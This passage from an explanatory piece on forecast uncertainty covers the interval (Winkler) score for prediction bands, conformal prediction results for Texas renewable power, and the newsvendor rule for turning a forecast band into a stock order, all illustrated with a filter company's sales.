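The *interval score*, also called the Winkler score, penalizes both faults. For a 95% band it is:

score = width of the band + 40 × distance by which sales fall outside it

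Lower scores are better. The 40 is 2 divided by 5%, the share of misses the band should allow. Moving one end outward by one filter always adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 40 whenever sales lie beyond that end. The move therefore lowers the expected score only if the chance of such sales is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A forecaster gets the best expected score by leaving exactly a 2.5% chance of sales beyond each end, and so gains nothing by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty.

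The table gives the expected score of three twelve-month bands for the filter firm.

| Band | If shifts never happen | With a 31% chance of a shift of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| ±274 | 654 | 2,337 |
| ±540 | 1,080 | 1,223 |
| ±1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the firm widens its band to ±540 and shifts never happen, its score is 65% worse than it could have been. If it keeps the narrow band and the risk is real, its score is almost twice as bad as the wider band's. The ±1,000 band contains nearly every outcome in both cases but is not the best choice in either.

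*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives real examples from renewable power on the Texas grid, with a 90% coverage target and band widths on a common scale.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bands | 48% | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| Adaptive conformal method | 73% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Conformal bands fitted to predicted percentiles | 90% | 0.48 | 0.71 |
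| Bands based on errors in similar conditions | 90% | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The last two methods more than doubled the width of the original bands and nearly halved the score. The best one estimated each band from past situations that resembled the current one, which made its bands slightly narrower for the same coverage.

A firm that checks its twelve-month bands this way needs many outcomes, because a few large misses dominate the average score. In a calm period the narrowest band will usually score best, as it would in the middle column of the filter firm's table.

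### From the band to an order

A firm that orders stock needs one number, and the right one is rarely the top of the band. If a missed sale costs the filter firm $15 in lost profit and an unsold filter costs it $5, it should order the quantity that has this chance of being enough:

15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 75%

Inventory researchers call this the *newsvendor* rule, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The table applies the rule to sales of filters twelve months ahead, which are forecast at 1,003. The last column includes the 31% chance of a shift of 400 in either direction.

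| Cost of a missed sale : cost of an unsold filter | Chance the order should be enough | Order, ignoring shifts | Order, allowing for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25% | 909 | 856 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 1,097 | 1,150 |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 1,233 | 1,467 |

A firm that allows for shifts should order fewer filters if unsold ones cost it more than running short. If the two cost the same, the width of the band doesn't change the order, but it does change how much the firm should expect to lose.

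Unnamed causes matter most when running out is far more expensive than overstocking, as it might be for a hospital supplier. In the last row, allowing for shifts adds 234 filters to the order, compared with 53 in the row above. The 95% point also depends heavily on the assumed size of the shifts, which the firm knows least about. With a cost ratio of 3 to 1, the order stays nearly the same even if the firm gets that size badly wrong.

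If the filter firm stocks up to the top of its 95% band, widening the band from ±274 to ±540 would raise its order from 1,277 to 1,543. In a year without a shift, almost all of the extra 266 filters would go unsold. The firm could reduce the cost of unsold stock by, for example, ordering material for 850 filters now and paying a supplier to hold capacity for more. It can use the wide band to decide how much capacity to reserve, then decide how much of that to use when the sale is closer and the band is narrower.
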